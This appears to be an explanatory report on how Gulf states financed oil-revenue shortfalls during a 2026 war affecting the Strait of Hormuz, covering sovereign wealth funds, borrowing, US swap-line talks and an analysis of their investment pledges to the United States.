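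The official estimate of a 245 billion riyal deficit for the full year looks optimistic. Al-Eqtisadiah calculated that the deficit had already reached 244 billion by the end of September, which leaves room for only about 1 billion more in the last three months. To meet the estimate, fourth-quarter revenue would have to reach about 332 billion riyals. Third-quarter revenue was 259 billion, according to Akhbaar 24's *ميزانية الربع الثالث*, a report on the ministry's quarterly accounts. A large payment from Aramco could close the gap, but without one the deficit will probably be bigger than the ministry expects.

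The Saudi cabinet has approved a 2027 budget with a deficit of 190.6 billion riyals ($50.8 billion), or 3.6 percent of GDP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*. The deficit is smaller than in 2026 mainly because the government plans to spend about $12 billion less. It expects only about $3 billion more in revenue, even though it forecasts economic growth of 10.9 percent. Officials may be assuming that oil prices will fall when more Gulf oil reaches the market, or they may just be cautious. According to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026), cuts to utility subsidies offset a 31 percent rise in financing costs.

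Subsidy cuts at home make large new investments abroad harder to defend politically, even if PIF funds them instead of the ministry. The kingdom's overseas plans may therefore be more vulnerable than they appear from its revenue figures.

The war's effect on the UAE's finances is harder to judge from public accounts because Abu Dhabi owns most of the country's oil and keeps its own budget, so the federal figures miss much of the loss. The forecast contraction of 3.9 percent is close to Saudi Arabia's, as expected for another exporter that can ship some of its oil without using the strait. Dubai has little oil and depends largely on trade, travel and property, so it is probably more exposed to the war's effect on visitors than to the price of crude.

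**Kuwait** faces the deepest contraction of the four, at 16.7 percent, and has neither Saudi Arabia's pipeline nor its large non-oil economy. Its fiscal year runs from April to March, so its accounts for the worst of the war will not be complete until spring 2027. Qatar's results are the best available indication of what Kuwait's may show, although Kuwait sells mainly oil, which is easier than gas to store and move in small amounts when the strait briefly opens.

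In early October, the cargo-tracking company Kpler found that Middle Eastern oil exports were approaching pre-war levels, but in mid-November commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65 percent below normal. Both can be true because some oil leaves the region by other routes and many of the ships counted carry no oil. The regional export total is more useful for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which can export some oil without using the strait, but Kuwait and Qatar still need the strait, where traffic had not recovered.

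## How a government covers a shortfall from its wealth fund

A finance ministry that loses its oil income still has to pay salaries, but it rarely starts by selling foreign investments. In 2026 the Gulf states mostly borrowed. Qatar also drew on its assets, and Kuwait changed its law so that the treasury could borrow from the country's long-term savings. The UAE asked the United States about an emergency supply of dollars, which surprised people who knew of its wealth.

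### The usual order

No rule fixes the order, but finance ministries tend to start with whatever is quick and easy to reverse.

| Option | Time needed | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and reserves | Days | A thinner cushion for the next shock | The treasury or central bank |
| Borrowing | Days to weeks | Interest | Future budgets |
| Higher dividends from state companies and funds | Weeks to months | Less money for the company's own projects | The company or fund |
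| Slower new investment | Immediate, but it only saves cash | Missed returns | Businesses and fund managers hoping for the money |
| Sale of listed shares and bonds | Days to weeks | Lost income, and a lower price if the sale is large | The fund, and later generations |
| Sale of private stakes | Months, sometimes more than a year | Often a steep discount | The fund, and later generations |

Governments turn to borrowing early because it lets them keep their investments. Suppose Qatar needs $10 billion. In the spring EnterpriseAM put the yield on Qatar's 2034 bonds near 4.4 percent, so a loan at that rate would cost about $440 million a year. If the government instead sold private stakes at 10 percent below their value, it would have to sell $11.1 billion of assets to raise the same amount. The $1.1 billion loss would equal two and a half years of interest, and Qatar would also give up the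 assets' future earnings. Selling makes more sense if lenders become reluctant or if the shortfall looks permanent.

A government can cover a shortfall by taking dividends from state-owned companies, though this only moves money from one part of the state to another. Aramco is an obvious source in Saudi Arabia because its profits are rising. QatarEnergy is a much worse one because it has to pay for repairs at Ras Laffan.

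When a wealth fund slows its investment, it keeps more cash, but the finance ministry benefits only if the fund pays it a dividend or lends it money, or if the government cuts its own payments into the fund. Kuwait had almost no such payments to cut. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Kuwait 'AA-/A-1+' Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2026), the country's main savings fund had received only one small transfer from the finance ministry since 2018 and was growing through its own returns. A fund must also keep paying into projects for which it has signed capital commitments, so a pause affects new deals first.

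### Why a large fund can be short of cash

A fund's size is the estimated value of its assets, while its liquidity is how much it can turn into cash soon without accepting a much lower price. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Abu Dhabi's ADIA are fairly close in size but very different in liquidity.

PIF holds roughly three-quarters of its assets at home and only around $220 billion abroad. ADIA manages $1.1 trillion and has virtually nothing invested at home, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, so its foreign portfolio is about five times as large as PIF's. PIF would struggle to sell a half-built city at any time, and more so during a war. Selling Saudi assets to Saudi buyers would bring in riyals, which can pay civil servants but don't add to the country's supply of dollars. Some of PIF's foreign holdings are hard to sell too. Patterson values its acquisition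 of Electronic Arts, an American video-game company, at nearly $29 billion, and a whole company is harder to sell than a few shares.

Foreign assets are therefore not always liquid, and the same is true for other funds that have moved away from bonds. *Brèves économiques de Doha* (2026), a bulletin from the French government's Direction générale du Trésor, describes QIA's shift in recent years toward taking stakes in businesses.

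KIA seems better placed. S&P estimated that Kuwait's liquid assets would exceed 550 percent of GDP in 2026, one of the highest ratios of any government it rates. But Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Kuwait at 'AA-'; Outlook Stable* (2026) explains that Kuwait does not officially report KIA's assets, so Fitch estimates them from the government's past transfers and assumed returns.

How much a government can draw from its wealth fund can depend as much on the law as on the fund's assets. KIA manages two separate funds: the General Reserve Fund, which serves as the treasury, and the much larger Future Generations Fund, which holds savings for the time after oil. Only the first has traditionally paid for the budget.

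| Fund | Role in covering a deficit |
|---|---|
| General Reserve Fund (KIA) | Pays for budget spending and is the first to run down |
| Future Generations Fund (KIA) | Legally separate from the budget; since September 2026 it may lend to the General Reserve Fund |
| QIA | A backup behind the finance ministry's own reserves |
| ADIA | Holds Abu Dhabi's surplus money, which the emirate can recall but seldom has |
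| Mubadala | A strategic investor with no regular role in the budget |
| PIF | Develops the Saudi economy; the central bank's reserves are the kingdom's traditional cushion |

Kuwait's government leaves KIA's investment income out when it calculates its budget balance. By that method, Fitch expected a deficit of about 19 percent of GDP for the fiscal year ending in March 2027. With an estimate of that income included, Fitch projected a surplus of 1.7 percent. The treasury would therefore have to finance the deficit even though the Kuwaiti state as a whole would take in slightly more than it spent.

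### Earlier shortfalls

Kuwait first drew on the Future Generations Fund in 1990, when Iraq invaded and occupied the country for about seven months, according to Arab News' *Kuwaiti government to borrow from Future Generations Fund* (2026). The fund later helped to pay for reconstruction. Foreign savings were especially useful because Iraq could not seize them along with the oilfields, but this was an extreme case because the government had lost its whole territory.

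The oil-price fall of 2014–16 was a milder and more typical test. Roll notes that Saudi Arabia then still held most of its savings in bonds at the central bank. It could sell these quickly, and it drew down its reserves while starting to borrow abroad. PIF has since become larger than the central bank, so Saudi Arabia entered the 2026 war with more state assets than a decade earlier, but a larger share of them was in projects and companies it couldn't readily sell.

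Qatar faced a different problem in 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties and closed their borders and airspace to it. Foreign customers withdrew deposits from Qatari banks, and the state brought money home to replace them. The budget was not the main worry, because gas exports continued. A government may therefore need its wealth fund to support the country's banks even when it can pay its own bills.

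The 2020 slump is the most useful precedent for Kuwait because the treasury nearly ran out of cash while the country remained extremely rich. In February 2021 Fitch Ratings (2021) warned that the General Reserve Fund could exhaust its liquid assets within months. The government could not borrow, the usual second option, because parliament had not authorized new debt. According to Gulf Business, it had already begun swapping its best assets for cash with the Future Generations Fund, which holds the nation's savings. The treasury got cash without a formal withdrawal or an outside buyer, but it was left with fewer good assets to sell next time.

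That same month the government sent parliament a bill to withdraw $16.3 billion a year from the savings fund (AGSIW, *Kuwait's government sends a draft law to the National Assembly*, 2021). Arab News put the fund's foreign assets at more than $580 billion, so each withdrawal would have taken less than 3 percent. But three years later S&P Global Ratings (2024) still described the fund as very hard to use for the budget, and Kuwait still had no law allowing it to issue debt.

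Two later changes explain why 2026 went differently. In May 2024 Kuwait suspended its parliament, which had blocked many fiscal measures, and in March 2025 the government passed a law by decree allowing up to 30 billion dinars (about $98 billion) of debt. Kuwait sold $11.25 billion of international bonds that October, its first such sale since 2017. Without the debt law, the closure of Hormuz would probably have led the treasury to draw on its savings within months.

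### What the Gulf states used in 2026

The war at first shut most Gulf borrowers out of the public bond market. Fortune (2026) describes an abrupt halt in new issues as yields jumped. Governments turned to private placements, in which a bank sells a bond to a few chosen investors. They raised nearly $10 billion this way in April, according to MUFG, which says private sales are faster and make the price more certain.

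Private deals may also have been less embarrassing. GlobalCapital's *Gulf sovereigns should not be cowed into the private markets* suggests that governments used to record-low borrowing costs disliked paying more in public. But the extra cost was modest. In March the UAE sold bonds at a yield only 0.16 percentage points above comparable US Treasuries, according to Arab Center Washington DC. That sale was probably in dirhams, since GlobalCapital's *Kuwait's $6bn is the perfect tonic for UAE bonds* describes Kuwait's July issue as the first by a top-tier state in the region since Abu Dhabi's issue two days before the war.

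The table shows the main transactions that S&P, GlobalCapital and Alhurra's *War Opens the Gulf's 'Vaults of the Future'* record.

| State | Borrowing | Use of wealth funds |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | $2.15 billion privately in March; $6 billion publicly in July | Law changed in September to allow loans from savings |
| Qatar | $3 billion privately in April | State assets drawn down, with no breakdown by fund |
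| UAE | $4.5 billion privately in April, by Abu Dhabi | No extraordinary withdrawal announced |
| Saudi Arabia | Talks on a loan of at least $8 billion | PIF itself raised $7 billion from bonds in May |

By late July, bond sales across the region had reached a record $112 billion for the year, Semafor reported. The figure overstates how much governments borrowed to cover lost oil income, because some of the new debt was for ports, pipelines and roads that avoid Hormuz, and regional totals normally include borrowing by companies and banks. But the total does show that lenders still trusted the Gulf. Investors asked for more than twice as many Kuwaiti bonds as the government sold in July, even though the United States and Iran had resumed fighting.

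Kuwait went furthest down the list of options. In May S&P expected it to rely on new debt and the General Reserve Fund, which had enough cash and short-term deposits for the government's needs. S&P warned that a long period of low oil revenue could strain the fund, but assumed that disruption in the strait would ease in the second half of the year. That assumption soon looked doubtful, and in July Alexander (2026) warned in *KUWAIT* that the deficit could exceed 20 percent of GDP and predicted more debt, a withdrawal from the savings fund, or both.

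Under a decree that Kuwait's government issued on 1 September, each loan from the Future Generations Fund needs cabinet approval and a stated purpose, return and repayment schedule, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026). New loans in a year cannot exceed the fund's average annual return over the previous five audited years, and total loans cannot exceed 10 percent of its net assets. The treasury must give priority to repayment, and only a new law can cancel the debt.

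These limits still allow very large loans. KIA has about $1 trillion, most of it in the savings fund, so the 10 percent ceiling may be close to $100 billion. That would cover more than three years of deficits at the $28 billion S&P expected for this fiscal year. The annual limit depends on returns that Kuwait does not publish. If a $1 trillion fund earned an average of 5 percent, for example, it could lend $50 billion in a year.

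Under the annual limit, Kuwait's fund could lend out of its earnings in an ordinary year without selling any foreign investments, but it would have less to reinvest. After a bad year it might have to sell some, because the limit uses a five-year average and could be higher than what the fund had just earned. For companies hoping for Kuwaiti investment, slower buying is more likely than sales.

The decree permits loans but does not commit Kuwait to a particular amount, and the country is still considering bonds. In November, Arab Times' *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5 years!* (2026) predicted that growing deficits would lead to more borrowing. The bonds and notes sold since October 2025 add up to $19.4 billion, so most of the five-year total seems to have been borrowed in little more than a year. Mohammed Ramadan, a former adviser to the finance minister, told Alhurra that the new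 safeguards would support the treasury without seriously eroding the savings. Yousef al-Houti, an Omani economist, was more worried that governments would turn an exception into a habit. Both could be right, because capping each year's loans does not make the treasury less dependent on them.

Before the war, Qatar planned to cover its 2026 deficit entirely with debt. It expected a deficit of 21.8 billion riyals for the whole year (Qatar News Agency, 2025). The deficit reached 21.2 billion riyals in the second quarter alone (Qatar News Agency, *State Budget Posts QAR 21.2 Billion Deficit in Q2 2026*, 2026), so the original plan was no longer enough.

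In May, Qatar's finance minister told the Milken Institute (2026) that he didn't expect to need QIA for some time, but by June Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the fund was expected to play a bigger role. Alhurra reports that S&P later said Qatar was financing its deficit by both borrowing and drawing down assets. S&P counted QIA's holdings, a budget stabilization fund and central bank reserves among the available assets, but did not separate them, so it is unclear how much of the money came from QIA.

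The Financial Times reported that Doha had turned to QIA to help keep the economy stable, and that some state bodies had been told to cut their budgets by up to 30 percent. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied that the 30 percent cut was a precaution from the start of the crisis and applied only to operating costs. His reply did not address the report about QIA.

Saudi Arabia's wealth fund, PIF, was itself trying to raise money. Besides issuing bonds, it signed a memorandum worth up to $15 billion with the US Export-Import Bank, a government agency that helps foreigners buy American goods (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's PIF and US Exim bank sign MOU*). The memorandum is a framework for possible financing, so PIF had not necessarily received any of the money. A fund that borrows to carry out its own plans is a poor source of cash for the finance ministry, and the two may approach the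 same lenders.

The UAE showed the least strain. Mubadala announced in April that its assets had grown by 17 percent to about $385 billion, and it kept investing.

There is no good evidence that Gulf states sold large amounts of US Treasuries. In the spring, Arab Center Washington DC found no sign of a rapid sell-off of their investments in general, and put their share of all US Treasury securities at 2 to 3 percent. Their true share may be somewhat higher, because American statistics often assign a bond to the country where a custodian holds it. Even so, if the Gulf states sold many of their Treasuries, it would affect US borrowing costs much less than if Japan, which holds about 13 percent, did the same.

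### The talks on emergency dollars

In mid-April the governor of the UAE's central bank raised the idea of a currency swap line with US officials in Washington, according to a story first reported by The Wall Street Journal and also carried by To Vima. On 21 April Trump confirmed that he was considering a swap line and said he was surprised because the Emiratis "are really rich", The Jerusalem Post reported. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that many Gulf allies had made similar requests.

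The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* explains how a swap line works. One central bank sells its currency to another for dollars and lends the dollars to its own banks or companies. It buys its currency back on an agreed date at the original exchange rate and pays interest. Because the dollars have to be returned, a swap line can relieve a temporary shortage of foreign currency but cannot cover a lasting budget deficit.

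A rich country can run short of dollars if it fixes its exchange rate. The UAE's central bank has to supply dollars at a set price to people who want to exchange dirhams. MEED notes that energy exports have historically brought in most of those dollars. The war disrupted those exports, but importers still had to pay foreign suppliers, and worried savers could also switch to dollars.

Ma (2026), in *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*, put the UAE central bank's foreign reserves at $270 billion. If people lost confidence in the dirham, the bank would need dollars within days. But it is a federal institution, and most of the country's overseas wealth belongs to Abu Dhabi's funds, which hold part of it in assets that take months to sell.

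Bessent told the senators that swap lines keep dollar markets orderly and prevent "the sale of the US assets in a disorderly way", according to The National (2026). A government that can borrow dollars overnight does not need to rush to sell shares or bonds to get them. On this view, a swap line would have protected American markets as well as the UAE.

Yet the UAE already had other ways to raise dollars. Countries without a swap line can exchange Treasury bonds for dollars through a program run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to To Vima. The UAE's ambassador in Washington denied that it needed rescuing. The UAE was also offering its own swap line to Bahrain, a poorer neighbor with a weaker budget. Bahrain had still not used it in July, according to Zawya's *Bahrain has not used UAE swap, in talks over F1 race*.

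Status probably explains much of the UAE's request. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has standing swap lines with only five other central banks: those of Canada, England, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, called the proposed line "an elite matter" and said it was "not about bailing out", according to The National (2026). Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) also described the requests as more about politics than finance. Emirati officials had some leverage, since they reportedly warned that a dollar shortage might force them to use China's yuan. Within days Bessent was presenting new swap lines as a way to strengthen "dollar dominance", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar's Role* (2026).

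The choice of lender would also have mattered, because the US Treasury has a limited pool of money for such loans, while the Federal Reserve can in theory supply unlimited dollars. The Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, which had financed a $20 billion line for Argentina in 2025, held around $218 billion (Axios, *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the*, 2026). Foreign central banks were using nearly $600 billion from the Federal Reserve's swap lines at the peak in December 2008, but it has usually reserved these lines for close partners or global crises. In June a think tank warned that using swap lines as a foreign policy tool could damage the dollar's special status (Bove, *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool*, 2026).

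The talks seem to have ended or stalled without an agreement. Neither government appears to have announced a swap line by early December, and the Council on Foreign Relations' October update still gave Argentina's swap line as the example of one from the US Treasury.

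## What the investment pledges to the United States consist of

In 2025, the year before the war, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar pledged a total of about $3.6 trillion to the United States. That is close to the lower estimates of the Gulf wealth funds' total assets, but the funds were never going to supply all of it. The total includes weapons, airliners and ordinary trade, and some of the deals behind it involve American companies spending money in the Gulf. The United States' potential loss from the March reviews therefore depended on how much of the total was investment and how much of that investment was under contract.

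### What each state promised

| State | Headline sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion in January 2025, "almost $1 trillion" in November | Four years for the original sum, none stated for the increase | Investment and purchases, public and private |
| UAE | $1.4 trillion in March 2025 | Ten years | Investment, and apparently purchases |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion in May 2025 | None stated | "Economic exchange" |

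The Saudi figure dates from a January 2025 phone call in which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Trump that the kingdom wanted to broaden its "investments and trade" with the United States by $600 billion over four years, according to the Saudi state news agency (quoted in Fortune 2025). The economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, then explained that the sum covered both investment and procurement, by companies as well as the state (Reuters, *Saudi economy minister says $600 billion package with US includes investments, procurement*).

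When Trump visited Riyadh in May, his officials presented the same $600 billion as a commitment to invest in the United States. The deals listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) fit the Saudi minister's description better. The deals with a stated price total about $283 billion.

| Kind of deal | Value | Main items |
|---|---|---|
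| Saudi purchases from American companies | $163 billion | Arms ($142 billion), gas turbines, Boeing aircraft, construction services |
| Technology spending "in both countries" | $80 billion | Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and the Saudi company DataVolt |
| Investment wholly or mainly in the United States | About $40 billion | DataVolt's AI data centers ($20 billion), three investment funds, a medical-fluids company |

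Only about 14 percent of the priced deals are clearly investments in the United States. Part of the $80 billion is also investment there, but that figure includes American companies' spending in Saudi Arabia and may count DataVolt's $20 billion a second time. The White House called its list partial, so the rest of the $600 billion could include more such investment.

The arms package alone was nearly double Saudi Arabia's 2025 defense budget, as Axios noted in *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025). The kingdom could hardly pay for it within four years without cutting other military spending.

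In November 2025 the crown prince raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) gives no period or breakdown for the new total. According to Economy Middle East (2025), Trump had already suggested $1 trillion in January, a day before Alibrahim was asked about it on a Davos panel. The crown prince probably raised the pledge more because of Trump's request than because he had a list of projects worth another $400 billion.

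The UAE announced its ten-year framework after its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, met Trump in March 2025. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) named AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing as the framework's main fields. Officials usually call it an investment framework, but it seems to include purchases too. *Celebrating the UAE-US partnership*, from the promotional website UAE USA United, calls it an "Investment and Trade Framework" and lists a $14.5 billion aircraft order by the airline Etihad among its "strategic investments". The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade group, also describes the framework as covering purchases from the United States.

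In Abu Dhabi that May, Trump announced over $200 billion of further Emirati deals. Only one of the examples in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) is an investment in the United States with a stated value, a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma. A $60 billion partnership between Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, and three American producers is for oil and gas production in the UAE. The $181 billion figure given for a cloud-computing program is its expected contribution to the UAE's digital economy by 2033. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, but gave no dollar amount.

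Qatar's pledge is the vaguest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025) describes an agreement to "generate an economic exchange" worth at least $1.2 trillion, which could include trade in either direction. The deals announced with it came to $243.5 billion, about a fifth of that amount. Reuters' *US, Qatar deals to generate $1.2 trillion in 'economic exchange'* (2025) highlights two items that make up more than half of the $243.5 billion: $96 billion for up to 210 Boeing aircraft, and a statement of intent that could lead to $38 billion of defense spending.

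In May 2025 the White House put its Gulf total at over $2 trillion, made up of $600 billion from Saudi Arabia, $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $200 billion from the UAE. Kuwait appears not to have made a pledge of this kind, although some reports credit all four of the largest Gulf economies with one. It could have promised something later, but no amount comparable to the others is on record. Kuwait is still a large investor in the United States through KIA, so a change in its plans could affect American markets without breaking any pledge.

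The $2 trillion total also mixes two methods, counting the full headline pledges for Saudi Arabia and Qatar but only the newly announced deals for the UAE. If the White House had counted deals for all three, including only the Saudi ones it gave a price for, the total would have been about $730 billion. With full pledges for all three, it would have been $3.2 trillion, or $3.6 trillion after the Saudi increase in November.

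### From a headline to a payment

A government's pledge does not oblige any particular fund to pay any particular company. The buyer, usually a state fund or company rather than the government itself, still has to find a project, agree on a price and sign a contract. The table shows how firmly each step normally binds the investor, though terms vary by deal.

| Step | What the investor has promised | Room to delay or withdraw without breach |
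|---|---|---|
| Investment pledge | A headline sum, usually over several years | Complete, at a political cost |
| Memorandum of understanding | To explore or negotiate a deal | Nearly complete, though clauses on secrecy or exclusive talks may bind |
| Signed contract | To buy or build once stated conditions are met | Only as the contract allows, for example if a regulator refuses approval |
| Capital commitment | To pay up to a fixed amount when a fund's manager asks | Very little, though the investor may be able to sell its place in the fund |
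| Capital call | To pay part of the commitment now, often within a couple of weeks | Almost none |
| Completed purchase | Usually nothing more, because the money has moved | None needed; the owner can only sell |

A deal can skip some steps. An investor that buys a company directly signs a contract and then completes the purchase, while one that invests through a fund makes a capital commitment and then pays capital calls.

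Emirati deals include both exploratory agreements and firm orders. At the Abu Dhabi meeting in May 2025, ADNOC's international arm, XRG, signed a framework agreement "to explore" investing in a Texas plant that would remove carbon dioxide from the air, while Etihad confirmed its Boeing order (UAE Embassy's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and US President participate*). XRG could drop the Texas plant and owe little, if anything. Etihad's order was binding, but airlines typically pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, which can be years after the order.

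A signed deal may also have conditions. In September 2026 the Emirati company Space42 and the American company Viasat agreed to form a satellite venture, Equatys. EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) explains that their combined contributions could reach $1 billion, but only after they form the venture and meet its closing conditions. If a condition isn't met, the companies might not have to contribute.

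Capital commitments are harder to back out of. Suppose a Gulf fund had committed $1 billion to an American data-center fund in 2024 and paid $300 million before the war. It would still owe up to $700 million whenever the manager asked for it. If it missed a payment, it could owe interest or lose part of its stake, depending on the fund's rules. But the Gulf fund could decline to invest in the manager's next fund without breaking any promise, and the manager might not find out until it tried to raise money for that fund.

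Official announcements often don't clearly distinguish between these steps. In March 2025 the White House wrote that Emirates Global Aluminium "plans to invest" in the American smelter, and in May that it "will invest". A year later the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) described the company as already building the smelter. Three weeks after that, an official press release in UAE Preferred (2026), the UAE Embassy's investment newsletter, described the company as "advancing plans to build". These descriptions make it hard to tell how much of the $4 billion has been spent, though the project may well be making progress.

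A single investment can also appear in announcements for years. According to UAE USA United, ADNOC acquired an 11.7 percent stake in the Rio Grande gas-export project in Texas in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The White House named an investment in the same developer's plant among the projects accompanying the March 2025 pledge. In May 2026 the Business Council listed the completed purchase of an 11.7 percent stake among developments since Trump's visit. The later announcements may refer to new steps, such as closing the deal, but they don't show that the pledge caused the investment.

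### Whether the sums are feasible

The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year. The main Gulf funds, including the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti ones, together invested about $119 billion to $126 billion worldwide in 2025. If the pledge meant new investment by Emirati funds alone, they would have to invest more in the United States each year than all the main Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025.

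The original Saudi pledge comes to $150 billion a year. Together with the Emirati pledge, it would require $290 billion a year, more than twice what the main Gulf funds invested in 2025. That total excludes anything from Qatar.

Investment would have to rise enormously to meet the pledges, unless they include much more than the funds' new investments. The documents strongly suggest that they do. The next table shows how much the UAE would need to invest each year, depending on what counts toward its pledge.

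| What counts toward the $1.4 trillion | Investment needed per year |
|---|---|
| Only new Emirati investment | $140 billion |
| Also US goods exports to the UAE, at their 2025 level | About $109 billion |
| The full value of joint projects, with 30 percent of it from investors and the rest from lenders | About $42 billion, shared with partners |
| Also $1 trillion that the UAE had already invested | $40 billion |

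The second row adds $31.4 billion a year in American exports, or $314 billion over the decade. That is over a fifth of the pledge, and the UAE would have bought most of those goods anyway.

The 30 percent in the third row comes from the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group whose founders include MGX, Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock. It set out to raise $30 billion from investors and expected borrowing to bring its total to as much as $100 billion. The White House included the full $100 billion in its list of projects accompanying the UAE's pledge, although MGX was one investor among several. If the UAE counts such projects at their full value, it can meet its target while contributing much less itself.

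The fourth row is less likely to be right. During the war, The Circuit's *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) described the $1.4 trillion as "planned and existing investments". But the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs says existing investments exceed $1 trillion and the pledge is for "a further" $1.4 trillion. UAE USA United adds the two for a total of $2.4 trillion. The ministry's account is better evidence of what the government says it promised, though the pledge would be hardest to meet on that account.

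Saudi Arabia cannot reach its target through ordinary trade. Its goods trade with the United States in 2024, exports and imports combined, was $25.9 billion. Four years at that level would total about $104 billion. The whole arms package would raise that to at most $246 billion, still more than $350 billion short of the original pledge. PIF's entire foreign portfolio is worth only around $220 billion.

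The meaning of a pledge also depends on whether the government counts gross or net investment. If an Emirati fund sells $10 billion of US Treasury bonds and buys a $10 billion stake in an American data-center company, its gross investment is $10 billion but its net investment in the United States is zero. The purchase could still be very useful to the AI industry, because the data-center company gets a new shareholder and possibly new money. None of the three governments appears to have said which measure it uses.

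### The governments' case that they can pay

The UAE bases its argument on its wealth. In April 2026, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba again cited the country's sovereign investments of more than $2 trillion and central bank reserves of over $300 billion, according to The National (2026). The reserves have to support the dirham, but a 5 percent annual return on the investments would produce about $100 billion a year, enough to cover most of the $140 billion without drawing on the capital. However, the UAE would have to put all of those earnings into the United States, and Abu Dhabi's funds also plan to invest at home, in Asia and in Europe.

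Emirati officials also expect more oil income. The UAE left OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits its members' production, and intends to pump more and reinvest the proceeds, partly in American energy. That could help a great deal later in the decade, but in 2026 the country's main problem was getting oil past Hormuz, which a higher production limit does not solve.

Saudi Arabia's economy minister, Alibrahim, defended the $600 billion pledge in Davos by saying the kingdom would spend "12 times that number" in its own economy under Vision 2030, which implies $7.2 trillion. Next to that figure, $600 billion is not absurd for Saudi Arabia if private companies and imports count, but the pledge has to compete with much larger domestic spending. Gulf Times put $600 billion at around 55 percent of the country's GDP, so spreading it evenly over four years would take nearly 14 percent of GDP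 a year. The later $1 trillion would take about 23 percent a year if the same deadline applied.

These arguments make large Gulf investment in the United States believable, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact amounts announced. The UAE's pledge also runs for ten years, so the UAE, unlike Saudi Arabia, could fall far short during the war and still promise to catch up in the 2030s, when Trump will no longer be in office.

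### How much they have delivered

The UAE has published more about its progress than the other two states, but its tallies use different measures. In May 2026 the Business Council counted more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" announced since Trump's visit a year earlier. Its list includes $65.5 billion of Boeing aircraft ordered by Etihad, Emirates and Flydubai, as well as arms sales and Microsoft's planned investments in the UAE. The council doesn't show which items make up its total, so Emirati investment in the United States could be quite a small part of it. Even if the whole $100 billion were investment, it would be well below the $140 billion a year needed to meet the pledge in even yearly shares.

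The list includes real investments. MGX joined a group of investors that bought the American company Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion, and an Emirati energy company agreed to pay $2.25 billion for Traverse Midstream, which owns stakes in American gas pipelines. The pipeline deal came after the war began, which is good evidence that Emirati investors were still willing to sign new contracts.

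Khaldoon Al Mubarak said in June that the UAE was exceeding its commitments. His claim was based on a progress report that showed the country "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE's press release. The release includes neither the targets nor the amount invested. If the Business Council's $100 billion was nearly complete, the first-year target must have been lower than $140 billion. A target that rises over the decade would be reasonable, since large projects take time to arrange, but it would leave most of the pledge for later years.

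In an October letter to the council, Al Otaiba gave a much larger figure, putting Emirati spending and investment in the United States in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes found that the projects and amounts in the letter did not show how he had reached that total. The embassy had earlier used the same phrase for 39 major deals in 2025 alone (UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East*). It may have included deals from before Trump's visit, or counted the full value of projects in which Emirati companies had only a share.

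The UAE highlighted $1 trillion in US investments at an Abu Dhabi investment forum in New York in November 2026, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported for The National in *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*. *阿拉伯聯合大公國對美投資達1兆美元 聚焦AI與基礎建設* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, makes clear that the figure is a cumulative total. It therefore does not show that the UAE delivered most of its $1.4 trillion pledge in under two years.

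UAE USA United was already using the $1 trillion figure on a page whose latest news is from July 2025. That page described the sum as an "economic relationship" that included purchases of American products, while the foreign ministry calls it "direct investments". Since the total was about the same more than a year earlier, it does not measure how much the UAE invested in between. Most of it is almost certainly older holdings and perhaps past trade.

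American statistics show far less direct investment. The White House's summary put the UAE's at $35 billion in 2023 and Saudi Arabia's at $9.5 billion. Direct investment normally means a stake of at least 10 percent in a business, so it excludes Treasury bonds and most of the shares that a fund like ADIA owns, which could explain much of the difference. The UAE has over $2 trillion in sovereign investments and could plausibly hold around half of them in the United States, but not as direct investment in this sense.

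Only energy has figures that allow a rough check on the pace of investment. During Trump's visit, the UAE announced a plan to raise its energy investments in the United States from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035, according to The National (2026). The Business Council put the current amount at $85 billion in May 2026. If the $70 billion and $85 billion figures use the same method, investment grew by $15 billion in a year and would have to grow by about $39 billion a year after that to reach the goal.

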